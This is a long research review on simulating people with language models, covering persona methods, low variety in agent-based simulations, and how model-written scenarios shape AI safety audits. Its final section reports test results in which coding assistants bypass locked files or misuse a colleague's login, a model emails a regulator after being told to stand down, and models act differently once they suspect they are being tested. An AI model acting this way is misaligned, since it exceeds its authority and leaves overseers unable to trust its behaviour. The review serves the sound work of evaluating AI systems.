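Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that base models are better suited to simulation because they learned from the writing of a huge number of people. Kang gives a base model an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself" and has it write first-person life stories. Kang then estimates the probability that each story's narrator has each characteristic, such as a certain age or income. For each real respondent, Kang multiplies the probabilities of that person's characteristics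 and picks the story with the highest product. The base model then answers the survey as a continuation of that story.

In tests on Pew surveys, simulated respondents given life stories answered more consistently than those from other persona methods and came closer to the real distribution of answers, including for under-represented groups. A life story adds incidental details and a personal voice to a list of demographics, so two simulated people with the same profile can give different answers. Kang's claim that much of the reported failure comes from asking assistants to play a role is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it. Respondents that do better than other personas may still differ from real people, and the base models that Jang and colleagues tested also missed their targets, though by less than the tuned ones.

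#### Which uses survive

Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for testing a questionnaire before it goes to people, exploring which direction an effect might take, and comparing broad segments of the population. They advise against using simulated respondents to replicate individuals or study differences within a segment. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend human participants for any research on how people differ or on rare behaviour. If a researcher only needs a rough estimate of what a population thinks, asking the model for the whole distribution of answers is more accurate than pooling answers from personas, and requires only one call to the model.

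*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two ways to combine simulated and real respondents. A researcher can use simulations to choose hypotheses and designs, then test them on people. Alternatively, the researcher can survey some people, measure how far the model's answers are from theirs, and use the difference to correct a larger simulated sample.

The correction can remove the model's bias, but how much precision it adds depends on the correlation between simulated answers and individuals' real answers. Even with unlimited simulated respondents and the best possible weighting, the variance of an average falls by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. Suchecki and Florès measured a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini, which would reduce the variance by 8% and make a survey of 500 people about as precise as a survey of 540.

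## What goes wrong when simulated agents interact?

In an agent-based simulation, many agents respond to one another, and the researcher observes the overall pattern. Researchers now use language models as the agents in simulated markets, social networks and cities. If one kind of person is missing from such a simulation, the other agents may behave differently too. In a survey, a missing opinion distorts only the counts, because people answer separately.

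### How a few unusual people start a crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why the mix of people matters. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the next, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If all 100 have a threshold of 50 instead, nobody riots, even though the average threshold has only changed from 49.5 to 50.

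Changing one person's threshold can stop a riot from spreading. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2, only one person would riot, even though the average threshold would be just 0.01 higher.

In a large population, let $F(r)$ be the share of people who join when a share $r$ has already joined. Participation then grows step by step:

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

It stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the population, and anyone with a threshold of zero or less starts unprompted. The table shows what happens when the average stays the same and the spread shrinks:

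| Standard deviation of thresholds | Compared with the first row | People who start unprompted | Final participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 100% | 4.8% | practically everyone |
| 10.5 points | 70% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 8 points | 53% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The lower two rows use the share of human spread that leading models reproduced in *BehaviorBench*. That test didn't measure thresholds, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows that a shortfall in spread of this size can shrink a mass movement to almost nothing, even if the model gets the average threshold exactly right.

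### The right average with the wrong spread

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, distinguish simulations that get only the spread wrong from those that also get the average wrong. If the average is right, they accept general claims about the group, such as the direction of a trend, but advise caution about exact frequencies and any single agent's decisions. If the average is wrong too, the simulation may reveal nothing about real people.

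Their example of a correct average is a guessing game from an earlier study by the same group. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Players who think the others will guess at random expect an average of 50 and pick 33. Players who expect everyone else to pick 33 will pick 22, and so on down towards 0. The highest number that could win is about 66, two-thirds of 100.

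GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose the numbers in between far less often than people did. The winning number depends only on the average guess, so the simulation could still predict it well. It would predict less reliably how many players came close to winning, because that depends on how the guesses are spread.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found less variance than in people. An appendix lists the other two as comparable to people, although according to the main text, one of them never compared its variance directly with real data. The seven low-variance studies used a range of models, temperatures from 0 to 1.2, and from two to about a million agents, so no single design choice explains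 the problem.

Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on variety, such as how opinions polarise, and five of these didn't check both the average and the variance. Wu and colleagues chose prominent papers and judged for themselves how much variety each question needed, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field.

### Three hundred trips to Chicago

An agent in a simulation usually takes one action at a time, so a model's default answer can become nearly every agent's choice. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B 300 times for a single destination for a traveller flying from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1, it chose O'Hare in 97% of the calls and Midway, Chicago's other large airport, in the rest. A simulation that worked this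 way would fly every traveller to Chicago, which is about three hours from Indianapolis by road.

For the main study, they therefore asked for a whole distribution in one reply. They gave the model the traveller's age and education, the departure airport and a list of 300 US airports, and asked for a year's travel plans with a probability for each destination. They repeated the prompts up to 20 times and compared nine open-weight models from three families. From Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B now spread its answers over 32 destinations. But across all 300 departure airports, 115 airports never appeared as a destination, while the major hubs were likely destinations from almost everywhere.

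Huang and colleagues ran the same test with 300 restaurants in Indianapolis and 300 home and kitchen products on Amazon:

| | Destinations from Indianapolis | Restaurants | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with a probability above 0.1% | 29 | 103 | 51 |
| Combined probability of the top ten | 75% | 49% | 79% |

The products the model was most likely to choose included a KitchenAid stand mixer and a Mr. Coffee espresso maker, and the restaurants included Starbucks, Chipotle and Subway. Big hubs and national chains are also popular with people, and the study didn't compare any of the model's answers with real choices, so it doesn't show that the model chose these famous names too often.

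Huang and colleagues argue that there is often nothing to compare such simulations with where they would be most useful, such as for hypothetical populations. But there was something to compare with in these three tests. US airlines report a large sample of their tickets to the government, and the number of reviews in the restaurant data would have allowed at least a rough check.

The models also disagreed about the most likely destinations. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models had the same top destination for only 6 of the 20 traveller profiles. So models that all name oak when asked for a tree can still disagree about where people fly. These differences don't add variety to a simulation that runs on one model, because all its agents share that model's preferences. Running the same simulation on a different model could produce a different society.

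Studies of cooperation show similar disagreements. Wu and colleagues describe one in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with a partner who cheated up to 30% of the time. In another, models never cooperated again after being betrayed. The studies also used different games and prompts, so the choice of model may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Berliners who cycle and stay in at night

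*GTA* (Lämmer, Colley and Ebel, 2026) compared a simulated city with real travel data. Its 35,769 agents represented 1% of Berlin's population, with personas based on a national mobility survey. Llama 3.1 8B planned each agent's day and chose how to make each trip, and route-planning software supplied the travel times.

The agents' overall choice of transport was fairly accurate. Their share of trips on foot was within 1 percentage point of the survey's, and their share by public transport was within 2 points. They cycled somewhat too often and drove too little, with the largest error just under 7 points. The errors were clearer within groups. Retired people and others without jobs mostly walk or take public transport, but in the simulation they made many of these trips by bicycle.

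Trip lengths were much less realistic:

| Length of trip | Survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 km | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| 2 to 20 km | 52.0% | 72.2% |
| Over 50 km | 1.4% | 0% |

Data from any other German state would have predicted Berlin's trip lengths and durations better than the simulation did. The cause could be the language model, the simple rule that sent each agent to the nearest suitable building, or both.

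Lämmer and colleagues ran the full traffic simulation only in the district of Wedding. At four traffic-counting stations, the simulation had almost no night traffic, and its morning peak was later and sharper than in reality. Congestion depends on how many people travel at the same moment, so if many agents have the same idea of a normal morning, they will create a traffic jam that a more varied population would avoid.

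They attribute the cycling, healthy lifestyles and quiet nights to "role model behavior", in which agents follow an urban ideal regardless of their social background. This resembles the pull towards the ideal that Sivaprasad and colleagues reported in GPT-4. But the night traffic may be missing simply because the agents represented only residents of Wedding, while the real stations presumably also counted taxis, deliveries and people passing through.

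The results also depended on the model. When Lämmer and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen2.5 7B, the typical error in the choice of transport rose from 4.1 to 11.9 points.

### Do shared defaults help agents coordinate?

People sometimes need to give the same answer. If two people can win a prize by naming the same number without talking to each other, they do best to pick one that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

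A model's default could act as a very strong focal point. Two separate calls asking GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 10 would match at least 94% of the time, because its answer is nearly always 7. People in the pooled digit experiments weren't trying to match, and two of them would do so only 14% to 26% of the time, depending on how the answers other than 7 were divided.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared models with people who were trying. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Those experiments had about 50 participants, who were told to pick an answer, to guess what another person would pick, or to coordinate with that person. If $n_j$ of the $n$ players choose option $j$, and there are $k$ options, the score is

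$$\text{NCI} = k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen players match. Multiplying it by $k$ makes the expected score 1 when players choose at random. If ten players have four options, and seven pick one while three pick another, a random pair matches 53% of the time and the score is 2.1.

The main comparison pooled answers from seven open-weight models. When simply told to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed substantially more often, which supports the idea that agents built on one model coordinate more easily.

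The most worrying result for simulations is that the models agreed even when asked simply to pick an answer, whereas people give varied answers unless they have a reason to agree. A simulated crowd could therefore gather at the same place or buy the same product, and a researcher might mistake this for social influence.

More reasoning did not improve coordination. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then picked the first option, which was a poor strategy because the options were in a random order. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer brought them up to or above the human level on both sets of questions.

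#### When matching is not enough

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that even copies of one model often fail to coordinate. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share a reward of 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without reducing the reward, but the two have never agreed what the light means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which takes 5 off the reward but guarantees a net reward of 5. Either player can also end the game early for a small reward.

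Without an agreed code, removing the wall is the best strategy. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat and interpreted its own signal correctly, so two copies of it could coordinate. But its partner GPT-5.2 took "on" as the natural signal for a dog. Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal contained no information. If Bob always guesses "dog" and both animals are equally likely, the average reward is 0.

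Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. It seems to have relied on a shared code that didn't exist. Newer models have not consistently solved the problem. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

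These results are compatible with those of Aharon and colleagues. Repeating one default helps when two agents must make the same choice, but not when an agent must act differently depending on what it sees, or when two agents must do different things. For example, if two cars meet in a narrow tunnel, one has to wait while the other goes, but two drivers who follow the same default will both wait or both go.

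### How researchers check their simulations

Long before language models, critics complained that the agents in agent-based models were too simple and that few of these models had any firm connection to real data, according to *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). Language models seem to solve the first problem because they can talk, remember and plan. The paper argues that they may make the second one worse, because nobody can easily trace why a model made a particular choice, the same prompt can produce different results, and personas can turn into stereotypes.

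One review covered 35 simulations with interacting language-model agents. The most common main form of validation, used in 14 studies, was to show that the simulation produced a familiar social pattern, such as an echo chamber. Twelve studies relied mainly on judgments by people or language models, often about whether the behaviour was believable, and 12 relied mainly on comparison with human data. These counts overlap because some studies used more than one main method.

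Believability is weak evidence because each agent can seem natural while the group is far too uniform. A typical answer may even seem more believable than an unusual one. A judge who reads one agent's day at a time would see nothing wrong with a bicycle ride to work and wouldn't notice that too many agents were cycling.

Reproducing a known pattern is weak evidence that a simulation has the right mechanism, because different causes can produce the same pattern. The language model's training data may also describe the pattern, in which case the simulation may be repeating the literature. Larooij and Törnberg accept that even traditional models can only show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, not that it is the real cause.

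Measuring the size of an effect is more informative than checking only whether it occurs. *OASIS*, one of the studies Larooij and Törnberg describe, simulated a version of Reddit and tested whether an early like or dislike influenced later votes. It did, as it does among people, but the agents followed the crowd more strongly. Checking only for herding would have counted this as a success. Larooij and Törnberg suggest this is because people are more critical, but agents that share one model may also react to the same cue in the same way.

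#### Adjusting agents to match a real city

One reply to this critique is to adjust the agents until they match real data. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) simulates 3,000 residents of Tokyo using GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent has short written notes about its tendencies, and these notes start out blank. A search program runs the simulation, compares the results with population statistics, and changes the notes for one group of agents at a time, such as a note that retired people tend to shop early. The program's score penalises changes that make agents less plausible or less varied. The program adjusts only a sample of agents, and each of the others receives the notes of the most similar agent in the sample.

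After this calibration, the agents' use of time closely matched a 2021 national survey, and their trips followed the daily pattern in a private dataset more closely than trips in earlier simulations did. Neither result is surprising if the calibration used the same kind of statistics. The paper does not make clear which data were held out for testing.

Its other tests may be more independent. In the busy Shibuya district, the simulated crowds gathered around the station and the main shopping streets, as real crowds did in smartphone location data. The agents also predicted how 1,200 people would rate their well-being on a five-category scale. They scored 0.43 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the best earlier simulation. XGBoost, an ordinary statistical method that doesn't simulate people, scored 0.45 after being trained on real activity and location data.

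Calibration can correct averages and restore some differences between groups. But simulations are often built to predict what happens when conditions change, and one that matches today's city may still get this wrong. For example, two populations with the same travel habits could respond quite differently to a new toll, depending on how many people in each are close to giving up their cars.

#### Testing whether the interaction matters

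In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) describe two ways simulations can go wrong as agents interact. Small errors can grow, for instance when one agent invents a fact and others pass it on. Agents can also gradually converge on the model's default opinion, which is hard to detect because every run ends in the same place and the results look reliable.

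They propose tracking it with a homogenisation index, which compares the variance of the agents' opinions at time $t$ with the variance at the start:

$$DHI(t) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_0)}$$

If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. However, the index can't detect agents that were too similar from the start. A population that starts with a quarter of the human variance and stays at that level has an index of 0. A high value isn't necessarily an error, since people who talk to one another may also come to agree. Interpreting the index therefore requires a comparison with humans.

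Their other proposal is to replace the agents with simple programs that don't interact. Each program picks its actions at random, with the same overall frequencies as the language-model agents. If the simulated society turns out the same, the agents' conversations probably contributed nothing to the result. This test could keep researchers from mistaking shared defaults for social influence, because the programs would reproduce the agreement without contact. Taillandier and colleagues have not yet tried either proposal on a real simulation.

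### Which conclusions tolerate low variety?

Schelling's model of segregation shows that some conclusions don't require much variety among agents. Its households move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences can produce strongly divided neighbourhoods. Wu and colleagues cite a version with language-model agents in which segregation appeared even though the agents were fairly similar. This supports the claim that mild preferences can be enough, but it doesn't show that they caused segregation in any real city, where structural racism and discriminatory lending also played a part, as Larooij and Törnberg point out.

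Other outcomes require disagreement. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no candidate beats both of the others. Agents that all give the same ranking cannot produce this deadlock, known as Condorcet's paradox.

The table applies the distinctions drawn by Wu and colleagues to some typical questions:

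| Question | Can it tolerate low variety? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can mild preferences lead to segregation? | Yes | Similar agents can produce the pattern |
| Does a rumour travel further in one network than in another? | Often | The network may matter more than the agents |
| Which way does average opinion move? | Sometimes | A few early movers may decide it |
| Will a protest take off? | No | It depends on the people with the lowest thresholds |
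| How unequal or polarised will a society become? | No | The spread is the answer |
| How bad will rush-hour traffic be? | No | It depends on how far people spread out their trips |

Taillandier and colleagues consider language-model agents valuable in games and training exercises, where a believable character is enough. They also accept using the agents to generate hypotheses, provided that the patterns hold when the wording, random seed and model change. For research into causes, they recommend using language models only as one part of a simulation with explicit rules. They do not think current models can support precise forecasts of, for example, an election result.

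As a quick test, Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the research question could still be answered if every agent were replaced with the average person. The test is useful, but it's easy to decide too readily that average agents are enough. Wu and colleagues say less variety is needed to answer whether a system can reach a certain state. In Granovetter's example, a riot of 100 people who all have a threshold of 50 would continue once it was under way, because each of them would see 99 others taking part. Simulating the average person is enough to show that such a riot could continue, but not that it would ever start.

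## What does this do to synthetic data and the safety tests built from it?

Researchers have to put an AI system in many situations to find out whether it misbehaves, and language models now write many of those situations. If a model keeps writing the same few, a safety test can miss the dangerous ones.

In an early example, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions, including some that test for a desire to avoid being shut down. Human raters found the questions relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels marking which answer showed the tested behavior. But raters who check one question at a time can't tell whether 1,000 questions cover 1,000 different situations or repeat a few dozen.

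Newer tools leave much more of the writing to models. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which it had used to test 14 models. A researcher gives Petri a seed instruction, a short description of a situation. A model called the auditor turns it into a scenario, plays the user and invents the results of any software tools the tested model uses. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript. *Bloom*, a companion tool by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), starts from a description of a behaviour, such as sabotage, and has a model generate the situations too.

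Models also generate personas and training examples. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues study whether models treat users differently depending on who they are, and they took their ordinary users from a set of synthetic American personas. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finds that training a model on synthetic documents doesn't stop it from becoming more broadly misaligned after it learns to cheat on tasks.

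### Situations the generator rarely writes

Suppose a risky situation makes up 5% of real use but only 0.1% of the scenarios a model writes. A thousand real sessions would contain about 50 instances, but a thousand generated scenarios would contain about one. If $p$ is the situation's share and the $n$ scenarios are independent, the chance of having no instance at all is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

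Now suppose the tested model misbehaves in 40% of these situations and never in any others:

| Share of risky situations | Expected number in 1,000 | Chance of none | Expected failure rate | Chance of seeing no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | practically 0 | 2% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 0.04% | 67% |

The tested model is equally dangerous in all three rows, but with the third generator it would have a two-in-three chance of a perfect result. With that generator, a researcher would need about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of including the risky situation at least once, and 50,000 to expect 50 instances.

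These percentages are invented, and a generator could also err in the other direction. Web text mentions airplane crashes far out of proportion to how often they happen, so a model might well write too many dramatic plots and too few dull mistakes.

Bloom has a diversity setting. At 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten basic ones, each with four variations. The variations add less information than new scenarios would. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 scenarios provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Gupta and colleagues found that a judge model's ratings of variety rose with the setting. This shows that the setting works as intended, but not that the basic scenarios cover what happens in real use.

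The choice of generator also affects what the scenarios are about. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions and classified how partisan the questions were. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A test of political bias could therefore give the same model different results depending on which model wrote the test.

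### How the seeds determine the score

The overall failure rate is an average over scenario types. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the test and the model fails in a fraction $f_i$ of those scenarios, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

The people who choose the seeds determine what share of the test each kind of scenario makes up. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the collection to 181 seeds, advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary".

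Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how much the scenario matters. They tested whether three coding assistants would do more than the user had asked. In one scenario, the assistant's login fails and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. In another, the user only asks questions, so the assistant has no reason to edit anything. In the third, the file that the assistant needs to change is locked. Each assistant went through each scenario 100 times:

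| Scenario | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's login | 1% | 6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Only questions | 6% | 31% | Kimi K3 |
| Locked file | 87% | 94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |

A model might fail 5% of the time in the scenario with the colleague's login, 90% in the one with the locked file, and 30% in the other. If the login scenario made up 80% of the test and the other two 10% each, the overall failure rate would be 16%. If the locked file made up 80% instead, it would be about 76%.

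The seeds can also change which model looks worst, so comparing models doesn't fully avoid the problem. Each of the three models had the highest failure rate in one scenario, and a test made up mostly of that scenario would rank it last. Averaging over all three scenarios can hide these differences. A second judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the assistants overstepped, and their averages were almost the same, at 1.38, 1.50 and 1.53.

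A single instruction within a scenario can matter just as much. Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file test with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra no longer bypassed the lock in any run, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. Without the rule, an assistant might have treated the lock as a fault to repair.

The rates for the question-only scenario are less certain. A human reviewer disagreed with the judge in three of ten sampled cases because the assistant had edited only comments or documentation. The judge was following its instructions to count any edit, but a stricter definition could cut the rates by almost half.

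Rankings are sometimes more stable. Gupta and colleagues tested four Claude models for a tendency to favour themselves when judging. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples given to the generator, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the generator reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every version, but the order of the others often changed.

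Combining audit results into one number involves further choices. *Shallow Beliefs* uses 101 of Petri's 173 default seeds and 8 of its 38 scores, then averages those eight with the results of two other tests, so Petri accounts for 80% of the final misalignment score. Leaving out seeds and scores unrelated to misalignment is reasonable, but the resulting percentage does not directly measure how often a model would misbehave in use.

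### Do stock names and plots give a test away?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Fortune (2025) reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included suspicions that it was being tested, especially when the scenarios were strange. Models trained on thousands of generated stories about Elara and Elias might also learn to associate such names with made-up situations. This conjecture is plausible, but the evidence suggests that models recognise tests mostly from other clues.

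*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate the probability that scenarios from a well-known safety benchmark were tests. The estimates were 0.90 to 0.98, compared with mostly 0.10 to 0.35 for real prompts. The model's reasons included contradictory instructions in 97% of cases, threats against the AI in 89%, and monitoring tools or suspicious technical details in 83%. Names of people and companies were not among the ten most frequent reasons.

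A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and asking whether something is a test suggests that it might be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the scenarios to make them more realistic, but still recognised nearly all of the new versions as tests. It may have left traces of its own style in them that a different editor would not have left.

When Anthropic revised Petri's seeds, it added background and more varied names and places, because it had found that the auditor filled in vague seeds with unrealistic details. It also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious and removed wording that implied a lack of oversight. In Claude models, the revised seeds reduced spoken suspicion by a median of 21.7%. A filter that made the auditor rewrite implausible messages reduced it by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. Anthropic did not test the names separately, so their share of the improvement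 is unknown.

Invented technical details can arouse suspicion. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, Kimi K3 wrote that a made-up file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". But only five of the 900 runs contained any hint that the assistant suspected a test.

Researchers who look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test can also mistake a different signal for recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat mainly tracked the format of the prompt.

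#### Unusual plots look like tests even when they are real

The evidence is stronger for plots. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by a "realism win rate". A judge model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and has to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it picks the audit, so audits indistinguishable from real use would score about 50%.

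When the auditor had real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to work with, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on tests of whether a coding assistant cheats on an impossible task. In a scenario where the tested model learns that it will be shut down, the same materials left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the plot raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

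*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* had a similar result for chat. Its trained models wrote user messages that were harder to tell from real ones, but the full audits were no more convincing. The harmful plots and unnatural course of the conversations still stood out.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, separates clues in the task from clues in the environment that a scenario is a test. Varied names and real code can fix the clues in the environment. But if the task itself looks suspicious, making it more ordinary may remove the situation researchers wanted to test.

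Real conversations can also look unrealistic. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it judged those with harmful requests to be the least realistic. Aiming for a high realism win rate will therefore tend to steer a generator away from rare, harmful situations, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can change a result. The auditor wrote four candidates for every message. A copy of the tested model criticised each one twice, the auditor revised it, and the copy picked the version most like real use. The win rate rose for all four tested models, for example from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the auditor followed its seeds less closely.

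In the more realistic audits, misbehaviour scores rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Each kind of audit found problems that the other missed. GPT-5.5 scored badly in the original audits largely because it took drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly told to stand down and had no human to turn to, a situation that never arose in the more realistic audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the original audits stated them openly, but went along with them when the more realistic audits hid them in routine work.

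Kissane and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the audits became more realistic. Their tests kept the same impossible task throughout, so the scenario could change less.

#### Invented names can hide behaviour

The names in a test may affect a model's behaviour even when they don't help it recognise the test. Many alignment tests use invented people and companies, as Zhong and colleagues point out, but models sometimes respond differently to real people they know of. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious than with an average user. It was also 5.0 points less confident that it would act as it had said.

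The average effect for well-known AI figures was much smaller, at 1.4 points of confidence, and Claude mentioned a possible test in only 1.5% of the runs. These differences are not obviously dangerous, but a test that uses only invented users could not detect them, however varied the names.

### Training on model-written text

Narrow synthetic data can do more lasting harm when developers train on it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied character names in 44,782 stories that models wrote in four languages. Two random characters had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name, the same as if 27% of the characters had one name and everyone else's name were unique. The researchers also tested ways to reduce the repetition.

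When the usual names were banned, the models overused other names instead, much as GPT-4o switched to 37 when Jang and colleagues forbade 42. The bans also more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registers, so the replacements were more often invented. A developer who deletes every "Elara" from a dataset could likewise end up with a different overused name.

What worked was keeping count across stories. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests several sets of names with a probability for each, a technique called verbalized sampling. A program scores every name by how often it has appeared, either in the model's earlier stories or in the current batch, whichever is higher. It then chooses set $i$ with a probability proportional to

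$$\hat{p}_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability the model stated, $s_i$ is the total score of the names in the set, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the program avoids repetition. Together, the placeholders, the sampling and the count cut the chance of a shared name by 95%, to 0.4%. The placeholders and the sampling alone cut it by 89%.

The method could count anything a program can extract, such as companies or plots in a set of safety scenarios, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried it only on names. They also did not train a model on the stories. Based on Hamilton and Mimno's counts, a few thousand stories might be enough to pass a default like Elias on to a model trained on them, but this is not proven.

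#### When repeated training loses rare content

The calculation for missing scenarios also helps explain model collapse, the loss of rare content when developers train repeatedly on model output. If something makes up 0.1% of a model's output and the next model learns from 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If none does, and each model only copies the frequencies in its training data, neither the next model nor any later one can produce it.

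Whether this happens depends largely on what developers do with the original data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes through the standard theory, in which each "model" is just a bell curve fitted to $n$ samples.

If each generation trains only on samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. This happens even if each generation's estimate of the variance is unbiased, because the random errors multiply and their product is typically less than one. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically falls to about 36% of the original after 100 generations.

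If the developers instead add each new batch to all the earlier data, including the original human data, the expected variance levels off at a fixed share of the original:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

For 100 samples per generation, this is 98%.

Careless filtering can undo that protection. For example, a hospital that keeps only synthetic patient records closely resembling its own patients will discard realistic records of conditions it has never treated, which would have been the most useful additions. Qiao and colleagues prove that if every generation keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance goes to zero even when developers never delete any data. They propose that institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw records, and this approach reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

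The proof covers bell curves and a filter with a single target, so it doesn't give a rate for language models. But developers filter synthetic text with judge models, and a judge that prefers familiar text would push in the same direction.

Rare situations can also become rarer when all the human data is kept. For example, if 50 of 1,000 human examples show a risky situation, and 9,000 generated examples are added of which 0.1% show it, the combined set contains 59 instances. A model trained on the combined set gets the situation in 0.6% of its examples instead of 5%, after a single round of adding generated data.

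### Human-written seeds, real sessions and fixed scenarios

People still choose the situations, which prevents a generator from leaving out whole categories of risk. Anthropic's researchers write and revise Petri's seeds themselves, and according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's main alignment test, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten descriptions. But the auditor still fills in the people, companies and course of events, and the people who write the seeds have blind spots of their own.

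Real sessions also provide the details. Lim and Neo took the beginning of a real coding session and had the auditor continue it towards one of their three scenarios. In a subset of 90 runs, these continuations had a realism win rate of 0.42, nearly the same as the 0.43 for the sessions they came from. Scenarios the auditor built from scratch scored 0.29. The comparison uses only ten original sessions, and in some runs the assistant never came across the colleague's login, so it had no chance to misuse it.

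Real data can be lopsided too. Lim and Neo filtered a public collection of 5,851 sessions down to 716, but a random sample of 100 from those would have included about 31 from a single software project. They therefore allowed at most four per project, and their 100 sessions came from 41 projects, all in English and using the same coding tool. Companies' own records cover far more, but outside researchers rarely have access to them. No record of past use can include situations that will arise only with more capable models. Petri's seeds are meant to anticipate those situations.

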